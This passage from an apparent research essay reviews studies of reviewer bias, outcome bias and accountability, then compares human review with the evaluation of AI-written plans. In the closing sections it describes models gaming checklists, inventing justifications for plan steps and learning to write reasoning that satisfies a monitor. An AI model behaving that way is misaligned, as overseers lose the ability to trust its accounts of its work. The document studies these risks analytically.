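Reviewers who know who wrote something may give that knowledge too much weight. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, studied this at a computer science conference. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for authors at top universities and 2.10 for those at top companies.

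If a reviewer who can't see the authors' names would accept a paper 30% of the time, multiplying the odds by 1.63 would raise this to 41%, and multiplying them by 2.10 would raise it to 47%. The experiment shows that the same paper's chances depended on information outside it. These figures don't prove that the reviewers who saw names were less accurate, because the experiment had no independent measure of which papers were good, and an author's record might be useful evidence about a result that reviewers can't reproduce.

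News headlines make errors easier to count, because researchers know which ones are true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines as less accurate when a label said AI had written them, whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had actually written them. This was partly because people assumed AI had written the labelled headlines without any human supervision. The AI judges in an earlier section similarly changed their ratings when researchers changed the name of a source.

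Not every experiment finds a penalty for AI. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), Zhang and Gosline had people rate advertisements and campaign texts by professional writers and by GPT-4. Telling people that a human expert had written a text raised its rating, while telling them that AI was involved made little difference. AI-written texts were still rated higher, but by a smaller margin. If a company shows reviewers who wrote each plan, people's plans might therefore gain as much as AI plans lose.

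As suggested earlier for AI judges, it would help to hide a plan's source from human reviewers until they have judged its content. If they then learn the source and explain any change of verdict, the company can see how they used the information and later compare both verdicts with how the plan turned out.

### Judging a decision by how it was made

Checking verdicts against results introduces another bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of decisions and their outcomes. In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but kills a small share of patients. Some descriptions said the man survived, and others said he died. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient survived, though the doctor had the same information either way.

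The bias also appeared in gambles for money, even though participants who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings. Participants had all the information the decision-maker had, but reviewers rarely do, so a bad outcome can be a legitimate reason to ask whether the decision-maker overlooked something. A record of the planning can then show that the plan was reasonable despite the outcome, as in the earlier example of the power cut, or that nobody checked the size of the database.

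Researchers have also studied how review affects the people being reviewed. Process accountability means having to justify how you reached a decision, while outcome accountability means having to answer for its results. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn beforehand that they will have to justify their process to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know the audience's view tend to adopt it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

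A human reviewer who publishes a list of approved reasoning steps may receive plans whose justifications follow the list. The section on training describes a similar problem, in which models learned to write reasoning that satisfied a monitor.

Holding people accountable for their process can also be less effective than holding them accountable for results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Over a ten-month tournament, those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for process, and the gap grew. However, process accountability led forecasters to share knowledge that helped others. Accountability for both had some of the advantages of each.

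Forecasters find out within months who was right and can learn from many questions. A company that moves its database once can't learn this way, and a plan with irreversible consequences allows no second attempt. The tournament is a reason to collect outcomes wherever they arrive soon enough, but it helps little with the first decision.

### Where the comparison with AI plans breaks down

Questioning can expose a student who bought an essay because the student has to answer without the ghostwriter. An AI system that wrote a plan by gaming a checklist still has all its abilities when it answers questions, and can invent a good reason for every step. Its answers, like the coding agents' reports, are only the account it presents of its work. Unlike examiners, evaluators can put the same question to many copies of the system separately. Disagreements might expose an invented reason, but agreement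 would prove little, because the copies have the same training and may invent the same one.

Source comparison can detect an AI plan copied from an existing document if that document is in the collection. It can't detect the database plan that a system found by trying four hundred variants, because none of them existed before the search. That plan is more like a bought essay. To detect it, the reviewer would need the log, or enough knowledge of databases to notice what the checklist leaves out.

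The largest difference is in how authors learn to get past the reviewer. A student sees only a few verdicts a year, while a model in training may receive many thousands and change a little after each one. Students and essay websites also adapt. Some websites include a Turnitin report with each essay, so the essay has already been through one of the university's checks. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith chose not to publish what they think gives bought work away, partly because the websites would use it to improve. But the bought essays in their experiments came from writers who had never practised against those markers, so the 82% hit rate doesn't show how well markers would do against a generator trained on their verdicts.
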